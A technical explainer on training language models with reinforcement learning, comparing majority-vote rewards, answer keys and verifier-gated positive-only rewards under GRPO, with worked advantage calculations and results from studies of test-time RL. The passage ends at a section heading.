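# Rewarding only verified answers versus rewarding majority answers when training language models

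## How a model is trained on its own answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from an automatic pass-or-fail test, most often a comparison of the model's final answer with an answer key. Answer keys cost money to write, and for new or very hard problems nobody may have one. Since 2025, many researchers have therefore trained models without any human-supplied answers, which is called label-free training. A common method is to reward whichever answer the model gives most often, but that answer can be wrong. One proposed remedy gives positive reward only to answers that pass an independent check, such as a formal proof or a program run.

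### From attempts to an update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a problem. Each training step starts with a batch of problems. The software samples several responses to each problem from the policy, with some randomness so that they differ. Each response, called a rollout, consists of reasoning that ends in a final answer. The rollouts for one problem form a group, commonly of 8 or 16.

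A short program then extracts the final answer from each rollout. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, take it from the last expression marked "boxed", a typesetting command that mathematicians use to frame a result. The score depends only on this answer, so a rollout that reaches the right answer by a bad argument gets the same score as one that reaches it by a sound argument.

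The scores change the model through a rule called the policy gradient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives its general shape, which for a whole rollout reads:

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(rollout | problem)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the rollout, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely. The advantage A sets the sign and size of the move. A positive advantage raises the rollout's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a rollout with zero advantage contributes nothing to the update. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, lowering a rollout's probability raises the combined probability of the other responses, whether they are right or wrong.

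The raw reward could serve as the advantage, but it would make the updates noisy. If all eight attempts at an easy problem succeed, a raw reward of 1 raises the probability of all eight, even though none did better than the others. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward on that problem. A baseline that does not depend on the attempt being scored reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

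Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict this baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the group's own average. For rollout i with reward r_i, the advantage is:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token (a word or word fragment) in the rollout receives the same value. The full method also limits how far one step can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither changes which rollouts have a positive advantage.

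### The advantage when rewards are 0 or 1

Suppose a fraction f of the group earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean reward is then f. A rewarded rollout lies 1 − f above the mean and an unrewarded one lies f below it, so the variance is f(1 − f)² + (1 − f)f², which simplifies to f(1 − f). Dividing each distance by the standard deviation, √(f(1 − f)), gives the form that Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives:

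rewarded rollouts: A = √((1 − f)/f)

unrewarded rollouts: A = −√(f/(1 − f))

Take a group of 8 in which 2 rollouts earn the reward. Then f = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each of the two rewarded rollouts has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each of the other six has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two sides balance, at 3.46 each. Other splits of the same group give these values:

| Rewarded rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each rewarded rollout | Advantage of each other rollout |
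|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

When few answers succeed, training makes each successful answer much more likely and each failed answer slightly less likely. When most answers succeed, training makes each successful answer only slightly more likely and each failed answer much less likely.

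In the rows for 0 and 8, every rollout gets the same reward, so the standard deviation is zero. Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the step. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves more generally that when k out of G rollouts are rewarded, the update for a problem equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average gradient of the rewarded rollouts and that of the others. The multiplier is 0.43 for 2 out of 8, reaches its maximum of 0.5 for an even split and is zero for a unanimous group. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong.

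Under GRPO, a reward of zero becomes a negative advantage as soon as another rollout in the group earns a 1, so "positive-only" reward can mean several different things. The formula also raises the probability of whatever earned the reward, whether or not it is correct.

### Three sources of reward

The simplest source is an answer key. A rollout earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

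The second source is the group itself. The software treats the most frequent final answer as the key and gives a reward of 1 to the rollouts that agree with it. This is called the consensus reward. The most frequent answer is called the majority answer even when it has less than half the votes. When it is correct, the same rollouts are rewarded as with the answer key. Wilson and colleagues point out that differences between the two kinds of training therefore come only from problems where the majority answer is wrong.

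The third source is a verifier, which is any procedure outside the vote that either accepts an answer or does not. It may run a program against unit tests, ask another language model for a judgement, or look for a formal proof. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. The system first translates the problem and the proposed answer into that language, then searches for a proof. A failure can mean that the answer is wrong, that the translation was faulty, or that the search missed a proof. An answer can therefore be verified, refuted (the verifier showed it to be wrong) or unproved (the verifier could not settle it), and "unverified" covers the last two. A verification gate is a rule that lets an answer earn positive reward only if the verifier accepts it.

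The sources can reward different rollouts for the same problem. Suppose eight rollouts end in the answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 20 and 31, and the correct answer is 15. An answer key rewards the two rollouts that ended in 15, while the consensus reward goes to the three that ended in 12. A flawless verifier that checked every distinct answer would also reward the two that ended in 15. But checking takes a lot of compute, and Chen and colleagues submit only the majority answer to Lean, once per group. On this problem, their verifier would find no proof for 12 and would not check 15. It is unclear what reward, if any, the eight rollouts should then receive.

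He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction among label-free methods in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They call a reward "intrinsic" if it comes from the model's own outputs, as the majority vote does, and "external" if it relies on outside computation or data.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

The consensus reward became common through test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues published in *TTRL* in April 2025. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the same questions researchers will test it on, without seeing the answers. For each question, the software samples 64 responses and takes the most frequent final answer as the label. It keeps 32 of the responses for training, rewards each with a 1 if it matches the label and a 0 if it doesn't, and updates the policy with GRPO. It then repeats the process with the updated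 policy, so the votes change as training proceeds. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes over the largest of their mathematics benchmarks and 80 over the smallest.

In the headline result, training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. This was a relative gain of 211%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model's score rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. The trained model's average single attempt also beat a 64-way vote by the untrained model, so training had done more than teach it to repeat its original majority answers. But the same model slipped from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and one Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

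It is surprising that this worked on AIME, since the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the questions at the start of training. Zuo and colleagues attribute the success to how widely the model's errors were scattered. The untrained model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses, and when that answer is wrong, any other wrong response still correctly earns 0. As a result, 92% of the rewards for individual rollouts were correct at the start. This figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because most of the correct rewards were zeros, and where the majority was wrong, every positive reward went to a wrong answer. More votes would not have fixed that. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for questions with two possible answers, extra rollouts make the vote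 more stable but cannot correct a model that favours the wrong answer.

By late 2026 TTRL had become a standard point of comparison. *SelectTTRL* (2026), for example, keeps TTRL's reward and update rule and changes only the choice of questions. Summarizing results since 2025, Wilson and colleagues write that label-free training often recovers most, and sometimes all, of the improvement that an answer key would give, but that the same rewards can also improve a model for a while and then ruin it.

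### Measuring the model and the verifier

Comparisons between reward schemes rest on two measures of the model. The first, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt is correct. If 2 of 8 attempts at a problem succeed, the estimate is 25%. The second, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by sampling n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and computing

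pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the same 8 attempts and k = 4, there are 70 ways to pick four attempts, and 15 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 55/70, or 79%. The gap between the two measures can be wide in practice. The model in that study, OpenAI's Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

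Pass@k matters here because pass@1 can hide a drop in how many different problems a model can solve. If one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another model solves each half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts per problem, the first model's pass@8 is still 50%, but the second's is 99.6%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats pass@k as an indicator of how many problems a model can potentially solve. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), recent work suggests that ordinary training on verifiable rewards raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k when k is large.

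A verifier's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Suppose a verifier examines 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and accepts 50, 45 of them correct. Its precision is 45/50, or 90%, and its recall is 45/60, or 75%. With a verification gate, the five wrong answers it accepted would earn positive reward and the fifteen correct ones it missed would not. Real verifiers that accept fewer wrong answers tend to miss more correct ones. On the *JURY-RL* training problems, Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0% for their Lean system, against 75.9% and 96.1% for a language model acting as judge.

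Does training reinforce wrong answers less when only verified answers are rewarded, and how much does that depend on the verifier's precision and recall? When does giving zero or negative reward to all unverified answers slow learning or narrow the range of solutions the model can find?

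## How a wrong majority answer gets reinforced

When the majority answer is wrong, the consensus reward gives a 1 to every rollout with that answer (a false positive) and a 0 to every correct rollout (a false negative).

False-positive reinforcement is an update that raises the probability of a wrong answer because that answer earned a reward. With GRPO and the consensus reward, it happens only when the majority answer is wrong and at least one rollout disagrees with it. If all 32 rollouts in a group end in the same wrong answer, they all earn a false-positive reward, but GRPO gives each one zero advantage, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

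### One problem over several rounds

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, give an example with 32 rollouts. Eighteen share a wrong answer, ten are correct, and four give other wrong answers. The majority's share of the vote is 18/32, or 0.5625, so the advantages are:

wrong majority: A = √(0.4375/0.5625) = +0.88

all other rollouts: A = −√(0.5625/0.4375) = −1.13

The ten correct rollouts get the same advantage of −1.13 as the four stray errors, and because there are more of them, they receive 71% of the group's downward push. With an answer key, each correct rollout would have had an advantage of +1.48 and each wrong one −0.67. The consensus reward therefore makes the correct answer less likely when an answer key would have made it more likely.

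In the next round, the software samples from the updated policy, so the wrong answer starts with a larger share of the vote. A toy model shows how this builds up. Suppose that the problem is isolated from all others and that the policy keeps one adjustable score for each of three options: the wrong majority answer, the correct answer, and all other wrong answers together. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and each update moves an option's score by its probability times its advantage. This step is much larger than a real one, to keep the table short. If the votes always match the probabilities exactly, the 32 rollouts change as follows:

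| Updates so far | Wrong majority | Correct | Other wrong answers | Advantage of each rollout outside the majority | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | −1.13 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 | −1.68 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 | −2.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 29.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | −3.11 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −3.88 | 0.24 |

The last column is the sum of the group's positive advantages divided by 32. The downward push is always the same size.

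The penalty on each dissenting rollout grows with every round, which might suggest that the pressure against a correct minority grows without limit. If v is the majority's share of the vote, the penalty is √(v/(1 − v)), and this does diverge as v approaches 1. But the number of dissenters shrinks at the same time. They make up a fraction 1 − v of the group, so their combined penalty, per rollout in the group, is

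(1 − v) × √(v/(1 − v)) = √(v(1 − v))

Bay and Yearick derived this multiplier, which peaks at 0.5 when the group is evenly split and falls to zero when it is unanimous. The individual penalty is also limited in any real group. A single dissenting answer among 32 gets −√31, or −5.57, and the total push is then 0.17, about a third of its peak.

A wrong majority therefore grows fastest while the vote is still close and more slowly after that. The slowdown does not help the correct answer recover. After four updates in the toy model, about 30% of groups would contain no correct rollout, and in the rest the consensus reward would still make the correct answer less likely. Once every rollout in the group gives the same wrong answer, the problem no longer contributes to training, and only updates from other problems can make that answer less likely.

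Shen and colleagues found a real case of this. The problem asks for the smallest integer in the domain of √(x − 1)/(x − 2), which is 1, though a common mistake gives 3. After training on the consensus reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 3 in all 32 test samples. They chose this problem because the result differed so much from that of their own method, so it shows that a wrong answer can become unanimous, but not how often that happens.

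### When only a few rollouts agree

A majority answer may have very few votes. Suppose that 5 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer, 2 are correct, and the other 25 give various other wrong answers. Each of the five then has an advantage of +2.32. In a group where 28 rollouts agree, each of the 28 has an advantage of only +0.38.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that giving larger updates to rarer rewards makes sense with an answer key but not with votes. A rare reward from an answer key marks a rare correct solution, which deserves a large update. When the reward comes from votes, however, its rarity means that the model's attempts disagree, so the largest positive advantages go to the least reliable labels. When they sampled 64 responses per problem on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024,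 answers that appeared 45 times or more were mostly correct and those that appeared five times or fewer were mostly wrong, while the correctness of those in between was hard to predict.

The argument holds for individual rollouts, but the total push across the group also matters. The five-vote majority produces a total push of 0.36, less than the 0.50 of an evenly split vote. Dividing by the standard deviation still favours weak majorities, because it multiplies the five-vote group's push by 2.8 and the even split's by only 2. Without that division, the push would be v(1 − v), which is 0.13 for the five-vote group and 0.25 for the even split.

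As a remedy, Yu and colleagues replace the GRPO advantages with fixed values of +1 for rollouts that match the majority answer and −1 for the rest. In a preliminary test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised accuracy from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. AIME has only 30 problems, so the first gain is about one and a half problems. They also added fixed advantages to a version of TTRL that already filtered out the ambiguous middle range, which raised average accuracy over three benchmarks by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on each of three models. Their complete method averaged 52.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 45.9% for TTRL, but most of that gain came from a final stage of supervised training on majority answers.

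Fixed advantages change the size of each rollout's contribution to the update but not its direction. In the 18/10/4 group, each rollout with the wrong majority answer would get +1, and each with the correct minority answer would get −1. Used alone, the rule would also remove GRPO's protection in unanimous groups, since 32 identical wrong answers would each get +1 instead of zero.

### Why accurate rewards can hide wrong updates

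When the majority answer is wrong, any other wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit", and it is their main defence of the consensus reward. If a fraction v of the rollouts give the wrong majority answer and a fraction c are correct, the share of correct rewards is 1 − v − c. This share is 25 out of 32 (78%) in the five-vote group but only 4 out of 32 (12.5%) in the 18/10/4 group.

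The defence therefore works only when the errors are widely scattered, as they were on AIME 2024. During training on those problems, reward accuracy stayed above 75%, although the majority answer was rarely correct on more than half of them. Zuo and colleagues surprisingly but correctly conclude that a weaker model can receive more accurate rewards, because it makes more mistakes and spreads them across more answers.

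But reward accuracy counts every rollout equally, while the update weights each one by its advantage. In the five-vote group, the 25 correctly scored failures have an advantage of −0.43 each, while the five false positives have +2.32 each and are the only rollouts the update reinforces. Even a reward that teaches the model nothing can have high reward accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially got 12.9% of its AIME attempts right, so giving every rollout a zero would have had a reward accuracy of about 87%, not far below the consensus reward's 92%.

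Shen and colleagues audited the rewards over a whole training run, using answer keys withheld from the training software. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 370 MATH-500 problems for 90 updates. The model's accuracy on those problems rose from 21.9% to 69.6%, but its rewards did not become more reliable. Reward accuracy was 94.67% in the first 15 updates and 94.21% in the last 15. False positives made up 82% of the errors in those last 15 updates. The small number of false negatives is not reassuring, because correct answers that the model has stopped producing can't be marked wrong.

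A more useful figure is the share of positive rewards that went to wrong answers. It follows from the counts that Shen and colleagues published for this run and for two runs with a Llama model:

| Model and problems | Rewards audited | Reward accuracy | Positive rewards given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 92,160 | 94.1% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 118,400 | 75.7% | 28.6% |
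| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC23 | 38,400 | 61.5% | 48.1% |

On AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, nearly half of the positive rewards went to wrong answers. Some of these rewards reinforced nothing, because only 630 of the run's 1,200 groups contained any disagreement. The Llama model's pass@1 rose from 12.4% to 49.5%, but its final pass@32 was almost the same, at 50.0%. The model had settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, and for half of the problems that answer was wrong. Training with an answer key brought the same model to a pass@1 of 88.2% and a pass@32 of 95.0%. When training on the consensus reward continued to roughly twice the computing time, pass@1 slipped to 47.5%.

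### Problems that get worse while the average rises

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compared how often three models answered each problem correctly at the start and end of TTRL training. Overall, the models could solve 44.5% of the problems both before and after training. They got worse at another 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

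The damage varied widely by model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on 53.8% of problems and newly learned 0.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse on 13.8% and learned 0.6%, while Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% and learned 0.4%. Qwen3-4B lost little because it already answered 74.4% of the problems reliably, and for those the majority answer was already correct.

The course of the votes resembles the toy model. On problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, Lin and colleagues found that the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training but almost never in the final third. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the "extinction window". Its end is marked by a collapse in the flip rate, which is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. The correct answer appeared in 41.1% of the Llama model's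 samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it collapsed. The model rarely recovered on problems where it had got worse.

Lin and colleagues conclude that degraded problems outnumber learned ones by 31 to 1, but this ratio overstates the harm. A problem that the model used to solve half the time and now always solves does not count as learned, although that is a real gain. The model can also still solve a degraded problem some of the time. The Llama model's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% during the same training, and only 46.2% of the problems did not degrade. Even if it solved all of those every time, it must still have solved many of the degraded problems some of the time. An intervention provides better support for the finding. When Lin and colleagues weakened or skipped updates on problems with suspicious vote histories, the share of degraded problems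 for the Llama model fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

In the worst cases, average accuracy falls too. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where it started at 0.8% accuracy. Almost all the majority answers were wrong throughout training. Agreement within each group still rose towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. All four label-free methods they tried on this model and benchmark collapsed, including their own.

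The model's score started at 0.8% and could barely fall, so this run is better evidence of false confidence than of lost ability. TTRL lowered the same model's score from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Wrong majority votes could explain that drop, but so could other training failures. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 72.4% to 76.1% on the same questions.

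When a model's most likely answer is wrong, voting over more rollouts would make that answer win more consistently. For example, if a model gets a question with two possible answers right 30% of the time, the bound that Wang and colleagues derive implies that a majority vote among 64 rollouts would be wrong at least 99% of the time.

### Why errors can cancel across a batch

The toy model covers only one problem in isolation. A real update sums the gradients from many problems and applies the result to parameters they all share. Wilson and colleagues argue that this changes the conclusion, because a wrong label matters little if the errors on different problems push the model in unrelated directions.

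They tested this by storing a compressed copy of the gradient for every response, which let them compute the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses. They then compared updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Even two updates based on answer keys are far from parallel when they come from different problems. In five models, their cosine ranged from 0.37 to 0.84. When Wilson and colleagues replaced one with a consensus update, the cosine barely changed in most cases. After they corrected for the noise from sampling a limited number of problems, the cosine between the consensus and answer-key updates was 1, within the margin of error, for all five models.

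In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 problems with a wrong majority answer and a mix of right and wrong rollouts. Wilson and colleagues calculated that an update rewarding majority answers would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of these problems, because the effect of the other problems in the batch outweighed that of the wrong label.

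Gradients from correct labels partly share a direction, so their sum over a large batch of B problems grows roughly in proportion to B. Errors with no common direction partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √B. The error therefore shrinks relative to the signal as 1/√B, however many labels are wrong. In three models, the shared part of the signal became larger than the part specific to single problems at batch sizes of 37 to 66. If the errors share a direction, their sum also grows in proportion to B, and increasing the batch size does not remove them.

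Wilson and colleagues checked this by corrupting answer-key rewards in two ways. In one, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule that applied to every problem, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct. The cosine with the uncorrupted update, corrected for noise, came out as follows for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the shared rule |
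|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are estimation error. The update still points in the right direction when 30% of the rewards are flipped at random, but points slightly away from that direction when the shared rule flips about as many. The errors of majority voting behaved like the random flips, in that they were no more aligned across problems than the gradients from a purely random reward.

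This also held when the model was trained. Qwen3-4B-Base began with a wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps on the consensus reward, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, almost three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong. Lin and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, but they tracked the problems their models trained on, whereas only three of these 134 matched or closely resembled a training problem.

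Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the two rewards are equivalent only for single updates. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-way vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps with the consensus reward, and to 84.5% with an answer key. In an earlier comparison at step 10, doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap. Errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03 against 0.001 for a random reward, so they built up a little faster than a random walk. The training evidence comes from one model and runs of 26 steps, which may be too short to show a feedback effect that grows with repeated updates.

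The comparison also left out every group in which all rollouts get the same reward from the answer key, since such a group has no answer-key update to compare with. This removed 92 of 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, including all those on which no rollout was correct, so the consensus reward could only reinforce an error. With the removed problems included, the corrected cosine was still close to 1, at 0.985, but the part of the update that pointed in other directions grew from 43% to 75% of the size of the answer-key update.

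Differences in training could explain much of the conflict with the other studies. Wilson and colleagues drew 256 problems per step from a pool of 29,000. The runs that went badly reused small sets of problems many times. Shen and colleagues trained the Llama model on 10 of the 40 AMC23 problems at a time, and Wang and colleagues made 240 passes over AIME 2025 in batches of 24. These batches are smaller than the size at which the shared signal dominates, and each time a problem is repeated, its own error can build on the previous one. Wilson and colleagues expect the consensus reward to fail when training revisits the same problems or when many problems lead to the same misconception. Their measurements also suggest why Llama models fared worst. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a problem's own gradient caused 0.8% of the change in its output in a batch of 64, but about 26% in a batch of 16.

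## What "positive-only" can mean

Three different training designs go by the name "positive-only", and they treat unverified rollouts in different ways.

A positive-only reward gives 1 to rollouts with a verified answer and 0 to all others, and GRPO then converts these rewards into advantages. A positive-only update skips that conversion. It drops every rollout that the verifier did not accept and makes the accepted ones more likely, as in training on worked examples. A verification gate on the majority answer checks only the group's most frequent answer. If the verifier accepts it, the rollouts that gave it get 1 and the rest get 0.

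The positive-only update is older than GRPO. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls it rejection-sampling fine-tuning or RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning).

### One group under each design

Take the earlier group of eight rollouts, which ended in 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 20 and 31, where 15 is correct. Suppose that the verifier is flawless, and that it checks every distinct answer except under the majority gate. Each rollout then gets the following weight in the update:

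| Final answer | Rollouts | Positive-only reward with GRPO | Positive-only update | Gate on the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 3 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | +1.73 | +1 | 0 |
| 9, 20, 31 (wrong) | 3 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Under the majority gate, the verifier rejects 12 and does not check 15, so no rollout earns a reward and the group contributes nothing. If 12 had been correct, the gate would have given the same weights as the positive-only reward: +1.29 for each of the three rollouts with that answer and −0.77 for each of the other five.

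Chen and colleagues measured how often their gate misses a correct answer in this way. While they trained Qwen2.5-7B, the majority answer was wrong and a minority answer was correct in 7.6% of groups at the start, 9.3% at the peak and 5.4% at the last checkpoint. In most of the other groups with a wrong majority, no rollout was correct, so checking more answers would not have helped.

The zeros in the last column are correct only if no answer earns a reward when the gate stays shut. But Chen and colleagues use a fallback reward that favours the more common of the remaining answers. In this group it would favour 15, which occurs twice, over 9, 20 and 31. It would reward a wrong answer that occurred twice just as much, so their full system is not strictly positive-only.

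### Why a reward of 0 is not neutral

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so a positive-only reward still penalises unverified answers whenever the verifier accepts another answer in the group. This produces the −0.58 in the table. A reward of 0 has no effect only when every answer in the group gets 0.

Replacing the 0 with a penalty of −1 doesn't change the advantages. The new reward is 2r − 1, where r is the old one. This doubles both each reward's distance from the group mean and the standard deviation, so their ratio stays the same. In the example, the mean becomes −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, which again gives advantages of 1.5/0.866 = +1.73 and −0.5/0.866 = −0.58. If every answer in a group fails, the advantages are still zero, because every reward equals the group mean of −1.

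The choice between rewards of 1 and 0 and rewards of 1 and −1 does matter in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, when it uses the raw reward as the advantage. Failures have no weight with rewards of 1 and 0, whereas rewards of 1 and −1 make every failure less likely, even in a group with no successes. *Limite 1B* (2026) shows in a short derivation that REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline moves the model in the same direction as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The positive-only reward and the positive-only update are therefore the same method under this form of REINFORCE but different under GRPO.

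### Why successes and failures carry the same signal on average

Penalising wrong answers sounds like the opposite of rewarding correct ones, but for an exact average over the policy's own rollouts the two are the same update. The reason is that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. Writing π(y) for the probability of a rollout y and summing over all possible rollouts:

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

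The first step holds because ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), and the last because the probabilities always add up to one.

Now let p be the chance that the verifier accepts a rollout, S the average gradient of accepted rollouts, and F the average gradient of the rest. The identity becomes pS + (1 − p)F = 0, or

pS = −(1 − p)F

The left side is the expected update when accepted rollouts have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, and the right side is the expected update when those weights are 0 and −1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this equality to compare more than twenty ways of computing advantages.

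For the example group, suppose the policy gives probabilities of 3/8 to the answer 12, 2/8 to 15 and 3/8 to all other answers together, and that a softmax computes these from three adjustable scores. Rewarding only 15, the correct answer, changes the scores by −0.094, +0.188 and −0.094, in that order. Penalising only the wrong answers changes them by the same amounts, because any probability the wrong answers lose has to go to the correct one.

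Subtracting a baseline also leaves the expected update unchanged, because the identity makes the subtracted term a constant multiple of zero. For the same reason, giving successes twice the weight of failures lengthens the average step on a problem without changing its direction.

This does not hold exactly in training, where it matters whether a model learns from its successes or its failures. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on only their correct or only their wrong rollouts, and the two kinds of model differed clearly in how varied their solutions were.

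### What breaks the equivalence

**Small groups.** The identity concerns an average over all possible rollouts, but a group has perhaps eight. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no success. A positive-only update leaves the model unchanged on those groups and changes it by a comparatively large amount on the others, while a failure-only update changes it on nearly every group. The two updates agree on average but differ in noise, and each step changes the policy that produces the next rollouts, so their effects can differ over training. Decugis and colleagues also point out that failed rollouts are often longer than successful ones, so the two kinds may change the model by different amounts.

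**Division by the standard deviation.** GRPO's pushes on successes and failures still balance on any single problem, but dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with large groups, GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. Because a training step sums gradients over many problems, GRPO with a positive-only reward can move the model in a different direction from a positive-only update on the same batch.

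**Several updates per batch.** Sampling takes a lot of compute, so practitioners often take several training steps on one batch of rollouts. After the first step, the rollouts come from an older policy than the one being trained, and the gradients no longer average to zero. Instead, their average points back towards the older policy. Subtracting a baseline therefore changes the average update, as *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), lowering the baseline works like extra supervised training on the older policy's outputs.

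A positive-only update has a baseline of 0, lower than GRPO's group mean, so it keeps the model closer to the older policy. A failure-only update is equivalent to using a baseline of 1 and pushes the model away from that policy. It can keep doing so indefinitely because log-probabilities have an upper limit of zero but no lower limit. Zhu and colleagues sampled 1,024 problems at a time and trained in mini-batches of 256, so most of their updates used rollouts from an older policy.

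The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled. Xiong and colleagues added this ratio to RAFT, limited its size, and called the result RAFT++. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 56.1%, almost the same as GRPO's 56.3%. RAFT with the ratio but no limit did worse than plain RAFT. Much of the gap between RAFT and GRPO in this experiment therefore came from reusing old rollouts rather than ignoring failures.

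Clipping, the limit on the ratio, affects successes and failures differently. With the common setting of 0.2, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a fifth in a rewarded rollout or fallen by a fifth in a penalised one. A token that starts at a probability of 90% can't rise by a fifth, so it never reaches the limit in a rewarded rollout, but in a penalised one it reaches the limit at 72%.

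Raising the score of one token in a softmax slightly lowers the probability of all the others. Tokens that appear in no rollout are affected only through this side effect. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so the side effects largely cancel. A positive-only update leaves a small net downward push on every unsampled token, while a failure-only update pushes them upward. The push is negligible under plain gradient descent. But Decugis and colleagues show that Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, can turn it into a full-sized step, because Adam rescales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients.

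### Summing or averaging the accepted rollouts

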